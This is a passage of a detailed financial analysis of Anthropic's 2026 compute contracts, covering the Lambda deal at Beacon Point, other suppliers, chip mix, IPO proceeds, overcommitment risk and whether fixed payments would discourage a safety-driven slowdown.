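A nine-month delay would move the first hall from the third quarter of 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Over those months, Hut 8 would owe about $195 million in interest on its notes and would probably collect no rent. The notes fund a reserve for debt payments, but Hut 8 has not said how many months the reserve covers.

Lambda's loss would depend on how many chips it had already bought. Holding $2 billion of chips for the first hall would cost about $100 million in interest over nine months, and holding chips for all six halls would cost more than $600 million. The chips would also age without earning revenue, and Rubin Ultra could be on sale before they were running.

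Anthropic should owe nothing for computing it has not received, but it would have to find replacement capacity, perhaps at a higher price. It might also be able to end the contract. According to 李, Nscale's contract with Anthropic can end if Nscale misses certain milestones or fails to keep supplying computing. The Nscale contract is only evidence of usual practice, but Anthropic's existing right to cancel the Lambda contract shows that it has at least one such deadline.

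Nobody has published the penalties for delay in either contract. If Hut 8 owes Nvidia compensation and Nvidia passes it on to Lambda, Lambda's loss could be small. Otherwise, Lambda could lose its largest customer because Hut 8 finished a building late.

### If Anthropic wants to leave in year three

At the end of year three, Anthropic would still have about $17.5 billion to pay. If the contract is firm, Anthropic bears the loss unless it can use the machines for something else or resell time on them. The companies have not disclosed whether Anthropic may resell, whether it can pay a fee to leave early, or whether its current right to cancel expires once the service begins.

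The usual terms of chip loans suggest that leaving the contract early would be expensive for the customer. CoreWeave says that the customer contracts behind its chip loans before August 2026 lasted at least as long as the loans (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). Lambda matched the repayments on its August loan to the customer's payments. Lenders could not rely on such a schedule if the customer were free to leave halfway through.

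If Anthropic could leave without paying a fee and did so, Lambda would still owe about $6.7 billion on a six-year loan for the cheaper set of chips. Loan payments, rent and electricity would cost it about $3.3 billion a year, or 57% of what Anthropic had been paying. Lambda could rent the machines to someone else for up to 43% less and still cover those bills. With the more expensive chips, it could lower the price by only 24%.

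Neither margin is very safe. If prices fell as the H100's did, by 57% in just over two years, Lambda would not cover its costs in either case. Its lenders would then be exposed to losses, and Nvidia would be exposed for the rent.

Replacing Anthropic may be easy if demand is strong. OpenAI withdrew from projects with Nscale in Norway and Britain in April 2026, and 李 reports that Microsoft took over the Norwegian one and Google planned to replace OpenAI in the British one. But Anthropic would be most likely to leave when demand for AI was weak and other customers were scarce.

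### If Lambda fails

If Lambda went bankrupt, its shareholders, including Nvidia, would probably lose their investment. Hut 8 would be the best protected, because its rent comes from Nvidia. Anthropic would have a claim against Lambda and would urgently need the machines to keep running.

If a special-purpose vehicle owned the chips and the right to Anthropic's payments, the lenders could try to keep both out of Lambda's bankruptcy and hire another company to run the site. They would have a strong reason to do so, because working machines with a paying customer would be worth far more than used chips at auction. If they succeeded, little would change for Anthropic except the operator.

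The lenders would control the machines, and Nvidia would control the building. If Lambda stopped paying for the space, Nvidia could demand the unpaid rent or ask the lenders to remove the equipment. Nvidia would probably prefer a deal, because an empty building would cost it more than $500 million a year in rent. Parties to large projects often agree in advance who may enter the site and keep it running, but there is no public sign of such an agreement for Beacon Point.

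Lenders could also find that someone else has a claim to the same assets. Dina cites a June warning from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, that when chipmakers fund their own customers, the deals are often poorly disclosed and the same asset may be pledged several times. There is no evidence that Lambda has done this.

If Lambda failed, Anthropic's losses would also depend on the timing. Before any chips were installed, Anthropic would lose only time and whatever it had paid in advance. By 2029, it might have products running on tens of thousands of machines at the site.

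### If nobody renews in year seven

Anthropic would lose nothing in this case, because it would have received the six years of computing it paid for. Lambda's lenders should also be safe if the loan lasts no longer than the contract.

Some newer loans last longer than the customer contracts behind them. In August 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years, backed by customer contracts averaging about three years. The agreement lets CoreWeave renew the contracts or rent the machines to others, under conditions it has not published. CoreWeave paid 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, one point more than in May, although both loans had the same ratings. Global Data Center Hub treats the extra point as the market's first price for the risk that no one will rent the old chips. That's plausible, but the two loans had different customers and came three months apart, so that risk may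 not explain the whole increase. If Lambda borrowed this way to lower its yearly payments, its lenders would share the loss in year seven.

Otherwise Lambda would own a building's worth of old chips with no debt on them, and it could keep renting them out at a much lower price. Lambda's rent for year seven would be about $629 million and electricity about $219 million, or $0.90 to $1.20 per GPU-hour if the building holds 80,000 to 110,000 GPUs. Anthropic is paying $6 or more per GPU-hour, so Lambda could cover those two costs by charging a fifth of that or less.

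The chips might not earn even that much by 2033. Newer ones will do more work with the same electricity, and an operator with limited power has little reason to keep inefficient machines. Lambda would then have to raise billions for replacements or give up the space. If Lambda's sublease had ended, Nvidia would still owe the remaining $6.4 billion in rent and would have nine years to find other tenants.

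## Anthropic's other computing contracts in 2026

Lambda is due to supply about 350 of the more than 15,000 megawatts Anthropic plans to have by 2028. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*, by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), gives the 15,000-megawatt total. Google, Amazon and SpaceX each have contracts with Anthropic worth at least three times as much as Lambda's.

### The main contracts

The table lists the main contracts in force or announced by early December 2026. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). TPUs are Google's AI chips, and Trainium is Amazon's.

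| Supplier | Signed | Value and term | Capacity and chips | Start | Right to cancel | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mar 2026, amended to Oct | At least $121.3 billion, to Jul 2033 | TPUs; capacity under Broadcom | Apr 2026 | Anthropic must pay the minimum | Anthropic's filing |
| Broadcom | 2026 | $160 billion or more, largely five-year chip leases | About 3.5 GW of TPUs, together with Google | 2027 | Unclear | Both companies' filings; value from a draft |
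| SpaceX | May 2026, amended to Oct | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Over 300 MW at first, now more; Nvidia | May 2026 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | Both companies' filings |
| Amazon | Apr 2026 | At least $110.0 billion, to Apr 2036 | Up to 5 GW; Trainium | May 2026 | Only for a serious breach by Amazon | Both companies' filings |
| Fluidstack | Late 2025 | $50 billion, term unclear | 245 MW at River Bend, the rest unclear | Q2 2027 at River Bend | Unclear | Company announcements |
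| Microsoft | Nov 2025 | At least $44.9 billion, to Jun 2033 | Probably up to 1 GW; Nvidia | Nov 2026 | For a breach, or for capacity not delivered | Anthropic's filing |
| Nscale | Aug 2026 | $44.6 billion, six years | About 460 MW; Nvidia | Late 2027 | If Nscale misses certain milestones | Both companies' filings |
| Lambda | By Aug 2026 | $34.9 billion, six years | About 350 MW; Nvidia | Late 2027 | Yes, after a missed deadline | Anthropic's filing for the value; unnamed sources for the term and capacity |
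| Volta | By Aug 2026 | $10 billion, six years | 133 MW in Norway; Nvidia | Unclear | Unclear | Press reports |
| Riot | By Aug 2026 | $9.1 billion, 20 years | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Press reports |
| AMD | Summer 2026 | Unclear | Up to 2 GW; AMD | 2027 | Depends on price, financing and other terms | Anthropic's filing |

The terms for the three big clouds come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which summarizes the prospectus as amended on 2 November. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. In the 10 November amendment, Anthropic disclosed about $10 billion of extra spending through 2033 under new agreements with Microsoft and Google, according to 金融界. It is unclear how much of this spending the minimums in the table already include.

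Broadcom helps Google design and produce TPUs. Broadcom has its own row because Anthropic also leases these chips outside Google's cloud, under a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing from them for five years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The $160 billion figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from an account of a draft prospectus (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*).

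Forlini also writes that Anthropic signed $417 billion of computing deals on 31 December 2025. This is probably a misreading of the filing, since most of the big contracts date from March to October 2026. The $417 billion is more likely what Anthropic has committed since that date.

The rows can't be added up, because some contracts pay for computing and others for buildings, and the same chips could appear under both. The agreement with Riot, a bitcoin miner, is probably a lease on a building, because it runs for 20 years and no AI chip stays useful that long, though Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* calls it a compute deal. The price of $455 million a year also fits a lease. It would rent about 240 megawatts at Beacon Point's average rent, but would buy only 28 megawatts of working computers at Lambda's price.

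Anthropic also has smaller suppliers. TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner, disclosed a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists the lease among Anthropic's arrangements. Akamai, best known for speeding up websites, has a seven-year contract worth about $11.6 billion. Its filings name Anthropic as the customer, though Akamai doesn't appear in Anthropic's prospectus.

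The absence of Anthropic's name from a supplier's filings is only weak evidence that the two have no contract. Cape Fear Advisors found that Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, don't name Anthropic in their 2026 filings, probably because each contract is worth only 2% to 4% of the supplier's revenue. Lambda isn't publicly traded, so it doesn't publish such filings.

### Why Anthropic ran short

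Demand for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, was higher than the company expected in 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that first-half revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Coding tools use especially large amounts of computing power because one request can keep a model working for hours.

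Earlier in the year, Anthropic acknowledged that the surge in demand had put "inevitable strain" on its network and made the service slower and less reliable at busy times, Channel Insider reports, citing CNBC. In May, Anthropic said a new contract with SpaceX would let it raise its limits on how much each subscriber can use, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026).

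The extra capacity did not end the problem. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The equivalent figures were 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of those limits may have been meant to sell more expensive plans. But Anthropic still bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, at prices it described as significantly higher than those of its long contracts, which suggests that it was short of capacity.

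To fix this quickly, Anthropic needed a data center that already had chips in it, and SpaceX had one. Ordering a new data center would have taken too long. Beacon Point will take at least 14 months from the first lease to the first finished hall.

### SpaceX's fast, expensive capacity

On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that this meant more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts within a month. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

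Those terms are now out of date. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares them with the October version. Under that version, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. The total is up to $120.5 billion. Either side can still leave on 90 days' notice, but only after January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

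Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that his company had requested the short notice period. SpaceX told US regulators that it could easily rent the machines to someone else or use them for its own AI models. Replacing the revenue might be harder, because one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

IDC (2026), a market research firm, noted in May that Anthropic had chosen SpaceX over neoclouds, including Lambda, for a larger and more concentrated block of capacity. By the end of August, Anthropic was also buying from Lambda and Nscale. The difference is mainly timing, since Lambda's and Nscale's machines won't start running until late 2027.

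### Louisiana and West Virginia

Anthropic's connection with Hut 8 began in December 2025, more than eight months before the Lambda news, when Hut 8 announced that it would build 245 megawatts of data centre capacity for Anthropic at River Bend in Louisiana. Fluidstack was the intermediary, and Google provided a guarantee. According to Invezz's *Hut 8 stock jumps on hyperscale AI data centre deal with Anthropic*, the deal included options on up to 1,000 more megawatts at River Bend and another 1,050 at other Hut 8 sites.

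The $7 billion that Hut 8 announced is the rent for 15 years, not the price of Anthropic's computing. The maximum of $17.7 billion depends on renewals, as does the $50 billion figure for Beacon Point. It is unclear whether River Bend counts toward the $50 billion that Anthropic had already agreed to spend with Fluidstack.

The River Bend options probably don't cover Beacon Point, because a different tenant leased it. But Anthropic now depends on Hut 8 for nearly 600 megawatts at two campuses, through two suppliers.

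Anthropic will use the first of three buildings at Monarch, Nscale's campus in West Virginia. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the site in March but withdrew during the summer. The full campus and its power plant would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to planning documents. The chip cost is about $35 billion a gigawatt, which is the same as Jensen Huang's estimate of Nvidia's share and supports the lower estimate of Lambda's chip bill.

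### Deals that should not be counted yet

Forkast mentions preliminary talks between Anthropic and Meta, but no price, capacity or signed agreement is public. Anthropic is also in preliminary talks with Nscale about a possible second $45 billion contract, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. Anthropic also expects to use more TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, but it left this out of the table of obligations in its prospectus.

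Hut 8's December lease is signed, but the tenant may not be Anthropic. secwatch.observer describes the tenant only as a developer of frontier AI models, which would also fit OpenAI and several other companies. Anthropic is a plausible candidate because it has options on other Hut 8 sites, but Hut 8 named Anthropic openly at River Bend, which is slight evidence that the new tenant is another company.

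### What rivals are buying

OpenAI's plans are about as large as Anthropic's. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI was planning in the summer a 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia for 2028 and hoped to build a 10-gigawatt one in southern Ohio. Nvidia was then considering guarantees of up to $250 billion for the Ohio campus, but in August it agreed to $105 billion.

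OpenAI was short of capacity too. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company was having to make hard decisions about which models to train and which products to expand.

The big cloud companies are both suppliers and rivals to Anthropic. Sean reports that Amazon had $165 billion of signed leases that had not started by the fall, about half of the $321.4 billion Anthropic had at the end of June. Amazon also builds many of its own data centers, so the gap doesn't mean that Anthropic will have more computing. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late.

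### Which chips the capacity uses

Most of the computing capacity Anthropic has lined up for the next few years will use Google's or Amazon's chips, not Nvidia's. The exact split is uncertain because several contracts give only a maximum capacity and SpaceX's current capacity is not public.

SpaceX's June agreement covered about 325,000 GPUs, which would need around half a gigawatt. The monthly price is now about 2.5 times as high. If the price per chip stayed the same, the capacity is now about 1.2 gigawatts. Adding the contracts with Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda and Volta brings the total Nvidia capacity to roughly 3.1 gigawatts.

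Sources differ on Anthropic's TPU total. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives about 3.5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom between 2027 and 2031. 22V Research (2026) reports that Broadcom expects 5 gigawatts of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 in 2028.

| Chips | Capacity | Share with 3.5 GW of TPUs | Share with 10 GW of TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium | Up to 5 GW | 37% | 25% |
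| Google TPU | 3.5 to 10 GW | 26% | 50% |
| Nvidia | About 3.1 GW | 23% | 16% |
| AMD | Up to 2 GW | 15% | 10% |

Google's and Amazon's chips therefore make up between 62% and 75% of the total. The count leaves out Fluidstack, Riot and TeraWulf because their chips have not been disclosed and their buildings may hold machines already counted in the table. The two totals, 13.6 and 20.1 gigawatts, are in the same range as Parekh's forecast that Anthropic will have over 15 gigawatts in 2028.

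Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, about half of it on short-term capacity. SpaceX's largest customer paid SpaceX almost exactly the amount Anthropic spent on that capacity, so Anthropic is probably that customer and probably spent about half of the quarter's total on Nvidia machines from SpaceX.

IDC argued in May that the SpaceX deal weakened the case that custom chips were close to replacing Nvidia's. That still holds for urgent purchases, because many companies own Nvidia machines and can rent them out at short notice, while TPUs and Trainium come mainly through Google, Broadcom and Amazon. For capacity that Anthropic can order years ahead, the contracts mostly support the case for custom chips.

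### What the Lambda contract adds

At full size, Lambda's 350 megawatts would be about 2.3% of Anthropic's capacity in 2028 and about 11% of its Nvidia capacity. If only the first hall is running by the end of 2027, Beacon Point will provide about 59 of the 9,500 megawatts that Parekh expects that year. Anthropic plans to add at least 5,500 megawatts in 2028, so Lambda's full 350 megawatts equal about three weeks of that growth.

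Anthropic may have a second, smaller contract with Lambda. Kahn reports commitments of at least $475 billion to the main cloud suppliers, including at least $389.9 billion to the four largest. That leaves about $85 billion for Nscale and Lambda, and Parekh's account of the draft prospectus puts the two at up to $86 billion. Subtracting Nscale's $44.6 billion leaves around $41 billion for Lambda, about $6 billion more than the known $34.9 billion contract. Other suppliers could account for the difference, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) also treats the known contract as only part of the Lambda commitment.

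The same analysis helps explain why Anthropic can cancel. The $34.9 billion commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease for its facility, according to the 2 November filing. This supports Patience's account that the missed deadline concerned a lease.

Anthropic has good reason not to use that right. Under the June terms, SpaceX's computing cost nearly twice as much per megawatt as Lambda's will. Even if Lambda is several months late, its machines would be a cheaper replacement for some of the computing Anthropic rents from SpaceX, provided Lambda can finance them.

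### Whether many suppliers mean safety

Forkast describes Anthropic's contracts as a portfolio in which no single political or supply-chain failure could stop Claude. This is partly true. Anthropic has software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which it says took years of investment to build. Few AI developers can use so many kinds of chip, and Anthropic should be able to cope with losing a supplier as small as Lambda.

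SpaceX would be much harder to replace. Its contract will cost about $37 billion a year, more than the combined Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums, which average about $34 billion a year. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, the first agreement would end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May, months before Lambda's and Nscale's machines are due. Other suppliers could help only if they had spare machines, and Anthropic's customers were already running into limits even with SpaceX's capacity.

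The suppliers also depend on many of the same companies. Google provides cloud services, designs the chips that Broadcom supplies and guarantees the rent at River Bend. Hut 8 is building both River Bend and Beacon Point. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so a war or earthquake in Taiwan could interrupt deliveries from nearly every supplier in the table.

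Reliance on credit is another shared weakness. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some suppliers need outside financing or credit support, and that without it capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding around 15% in November, and that Nvidia said its support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective". Musk had gone further in October, writing that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without much revenue outside AI data centers. SpaceX competes with those companies, so he has an interest in saying this, but the bond yields suggest he is at least partly right.

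The large cloud providers have less trouble raising money, but they compete with Anthropic. The prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first, and that they learn about Anthropic's business by supplying it. All three have also invested in Anthropic, but their influence as shareholders is limited because its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Their control over when Anthropic gets its machines probably matters more.

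Buying from many suppliers therefore protects Anthropic well against the failure of a small one, but much less against a chip shortage, a credit squeeze or SpaceX's departure. It doesn't protect Anthropic against a fall in demand for Claude, because Anthropic would still owe minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

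## Fixed commitments and the share listing

On 1 September 2026, a day after the Lambda news, the newsletter Digjitale Signal wrote that Anthropic had locked in about $45 billion of compute for six years before its share listing. The claim refers to the Nscale contract in West Virginia, not the Lambda deal. The two are easy to confuse because both suppliers are neoclouds, both contracts reportedly run for six years, and the press reported them within a week of each other.

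Neither contract is guaranteed, because Nscale still has to secure the funding to deliver and Anthropic has a right to cancel its contract with Lambda.

The newsletter also argued that a contract like this turns a variable cost into a fixed debt. *Anthropic Just Committed $35 Billion to Compute* (Ehsan, 2026) makes a similar argument about the Lambda contract itself, assuming that it is take-or-pay.

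### Fixed costs and debts

A non-cancellable commitment is a payment the buyer owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The danger is that the buyer's revenue could fall while the payment stays the same. If Anthropic's revenue fell by 20% from its third-quarter level, from $17.0 billion to $13.6 billion, and its $9.9 billion compute bill were entirely fixed, it would spend 73 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, up from 58 cents. If it rented all its computing by the hour, it could cut the bill by 20% as well and still spend 58 cents.

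A debt is harder to escape than a computing commitment because the borrower has already received the money and has to repay it regardless, whereas Anthropic generally pays for computing as suppliers deliver it. Sean points out that even the big clouds' guaranteed minimums become revenue only as each block of capacity is built, powered and handed over. The Lambda contract probably works the same way.

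Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom is much closer to a fixed debt. Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion through notes that cover the rent on Anthropic's chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest compounds rather than being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion, even if it no longer needed the chips. No similar loan has been reported for the Lambda contract.

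If flexible capacity costs about twice as much as reserved capacity, as SpaceX's does compared with Lambda's, a long contract is cheaper for any buyer that expects to use more than half of what it reserves. But chip rental prices can fall by half in two or three years. In a glut, Anthropic could pay more under a long contract than by the hour, even if it used every machine it reserved.

### The totals in circulation

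The press has published at least six totals for Anthropic's commitments, and they count different things.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | The Information, September | Reported deals from 11 months, added up |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, from a draft prospectus | Six partners over roughly a decade |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini, from the October prospectus | $417 billion of commitments plus $125 billion to $150 billion of later capacity |
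| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, from the October prospectus | Cloud purchases and leased chips |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Purchase and lease obligations to 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

The first two totals are nearly equal, but neither confirms the other, because The Information added up deals from press reports while Reuters took its total from Anthropic's draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) also warns that the draft's $518 billion covers a different period from the $895 billion. Much of the apparent growth during the autumn therefore probably came from counting more kinds of contract, not from new deals.

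The last increase did involve new deals. 金融界 reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend about $10 billion more with Microsoft and Google, yet the total rose by only $5.5 billion. Either the earlier figure already included part of that spending or another commitment shrank.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates it will pay $150 billion to $175 billion on top of the $900.9 billion, under agreements without a fixed value. This would bring the total above $1 trillion. Most of the additional amount is probably for the extra Google capacity planned for 2028 to 2031.

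### How much of the total is firm

Anthropic names Lambda in the prospectus. The first of the two November amendments listed Lambda's lease as a condition, and the second disclosed a right to cancel, so the deadline for the lease may have passed between them.

The Lambda contract makes up just under 4% of the $900.9 billion. It almost certainly belongs to the conditional portion, which Anthropic put at $213.8 billion on 2 November. The agreements in that portion either include a termination right or depend on conditions such as the supplier securing financing, a building or regulatory approval. Only about $4.3 billion of the portion is due by September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which is consistent with the Lambda contract starting late that year.

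The SpaceX contract is probably not in the conditional portion, even though either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceX's fees for June to September 2027 alone would be about $12 billion, far more than the $4.3 billion. Anthropic would avoid roughly another $90 billion if it gave notice as soon as it could.

Anthropic's commitments come to about $590 billion, excluding the conditional agreements and the SpaceX payments it could avoid. This includes the $276.2 billion of minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, though Microsoft's part would shrink if Anthropic canceled capacity that arrived late.

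### When the payments fall due

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the figures for the next year and for the period to the end of 2030. The other amounts and the averages follow from those figures.

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
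| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The most demanding years are 2028 to 2030, when Anthropic is due to pay $117 billion a year for compute. To keep compute spending at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic's payments after 2030 are lower per year, but what they buy may be less useful. Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. In the 2040s, Anthropic could still be paying for electricity and buildings long after the original chips became obsolete, and it would need to pay for new chips as well.

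### The third-quarter results

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third and, by the company's account, was more than 12 times as high as a year earlier. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose 77% from the second quarter. These costs therefore increased from 48% of revenue to 58%, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

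Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's spending on short-term compute resulted from a shortage, not from buying too much. If long contracts had provided the same machines at half the price, the company would have saved $2.5 billion and made an operating profit even after the donation charges. If it made a mistake, it was signing too few long contracts a year or two earlier.

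The net loss of $23.3 billion looks much worse but is a poor measure of Anthropic's ability to pay its suppliers. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. As the shares rose in value, accounting rules required it to record a larger obligation to the noteholders, and the increase counted as a loss although no cash left the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the same explanation for the first half's loss of about $80 billion and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for that period.

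### Whether Anthropic has overcommitted

Kahn writes that Anthropic must pay many of its suppliers regardless of use, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. At the end of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, or 15% of what it must pay suppliers in the year to September 2027.

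Anthropic is trying to narrow this gap by offering businesses lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with minimum payments. It also has more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months, so losing a few would do little harm. But a better or cheaper rival model could draw away thousands of customers at once.

Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% ($6.8 billion) in the second quarter to 47% ($5.4 billion) in the third. Anthropic tells investors that it expects its growth rate to decline and that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

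Cape Fear Advisors gives two possible totals for Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters after September 2026. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, the total is $193.6 billion, and the $70.7 billion due to suppliers would be 37% of it. The slower path gives $81.7 billion, which matches a growth rate that shrinks by about two-thirds every quarter, as it did between the second quarter and the third. Supplier payments would then be 87% of revenue, and Anthropic would almost certainly lose money.

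The slower path is too pessimistic if a shortage of machines held growth back. Most companies in Futurum's November survey had run into Claude's limits, and Parekh quotes The Information's judgment that each server Anthropic plugs in sooner could be "wildly profitable". Mowshowitz expects growth to have picked up in the fourth quarter.

But he doesn't attribute the slowdown to a shortage. He writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI, that users disliked several of its Opus models and that some people blame the season. These explanations could all be partly right. In any case, a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence about demand in 2029, when the payments will be much larger.

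Another danger is that Anthropic might have to charge less for Claude while long contracts still hold it to 2026 prices for compute. Its main defense is compute efficiency, which it reports has improved more than fourfold, letting it serve more customers with the same machines. But if those customers don't come, Anthropic will have more capacity than it needs.

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a company with too little computing capacity could lose customers to competitors, while one with too much might not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. This rule is sensible, but it depends on Anthropic's own forecasts, and Amodei described it before the company signed most of its current contracts.

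### What the listing raised

Anthropic had enough money for the Lambda contract alone, so Ehsan's headline, which says it had not raised the money, was misleading. He quotes the strategist Neil Campling, who said in September that "we're likely to need that IPO to raise money". But at the end of that month, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly four times the contract's full value. It had raised about $141 billion in its history and, as Mowshowitz notes, had spent very little of it.

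Campling's argument had some merit for the commitments as a whole, and the listing raised more than the $81 billion usually cited. Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That total excludes another 147 million shares, which the banks running the sale then used their option to buy.

Anthropic (2026) reported two days later that the public sale had raised $93.5 billion, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. It also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion from the two sales before fees.

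More than a fifth of that money came from those seven companies, several of which supply Anthropic directly. This is the kind of circular financing critics describe at Nvidia, but most of the money came from investors with no chips or computing to sell. A day before pricing, Anthropic still expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for at most $64.4 billion. It sold more shares at a higher price, to buyers who could already read about the $900.9 billion of commitments. The commitments didn't deter those buyers, who could all be wrong about the company's growth.

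One rough test of the overcommitment argument is to assume that revenue stops growing. In the table, revenue and non-compute costs, excluding the donation charges, stay at their third-quarter levels until the end of 2030.

| October 2026 to December 2030 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments at the start | 132 |
| Received from the listing and private sale | 118 |
| Revenue | 288 |
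| Costs other than compute | −96 |
| Purchase and lease obligations | −452 |
| Left at the end of 2030 | −10 |

Anthropic could pay nearly everything due by the end of 2030 even with no growth for more than four years. Canceling the Lambda contract would save roughly $17 billion over that period, more than enough to cover the shortfall. The estimate leaves out taxes, interest and any short-term compute, but it also assumes that every supplier delivers on time, which is unlikely.

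Anthropic would then enter 2031 with almost no cash and up to $449 billion still to pay. If revenue fell, it would run out of cash sooner. Without growth, Anthropic could therefore meet its commitments for several years but not for their full term, so the claim that it has overcommitted is weak for 2027 and much stronger for the early 2030s.

### If Anthropic slowed down for safety

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has duties beyond profit. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic might therefore have a reason to slow its research while its computing contracts are still running.

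Published accounts of the prospectus do not mention a clause that would reduce Anthropic's payments if it decided to train fewer models, or any estimate of the cost. The known terms suggest that Anthropic would get little relief. For example, it can leave the Amazon contract only after a serious breach by Amazon.

If Anthropic paused training, it could still use much of its research capacity to serve customers who were running into limits, and its revenue might even rise for a while. Serving customers took at most a quarter of its compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that serving them cost $2.4 billion and that research cost another $9.7 billion. The second figure is probably the total for both, because the whole compute bill for the second quarter was only $5.6 billion.

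If rivals kept improving their models and customers eventually moved to them, Anthropic would have less revenue but the same minimum payments. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company even if its rivals didn't, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. The contracts give Anthropic a financial reason not to slow down alone, though it may have others.

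If Anthropic slowed down, shareholders could not easily force it to speed up again. Its founders control 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose most of the directors. But Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers.
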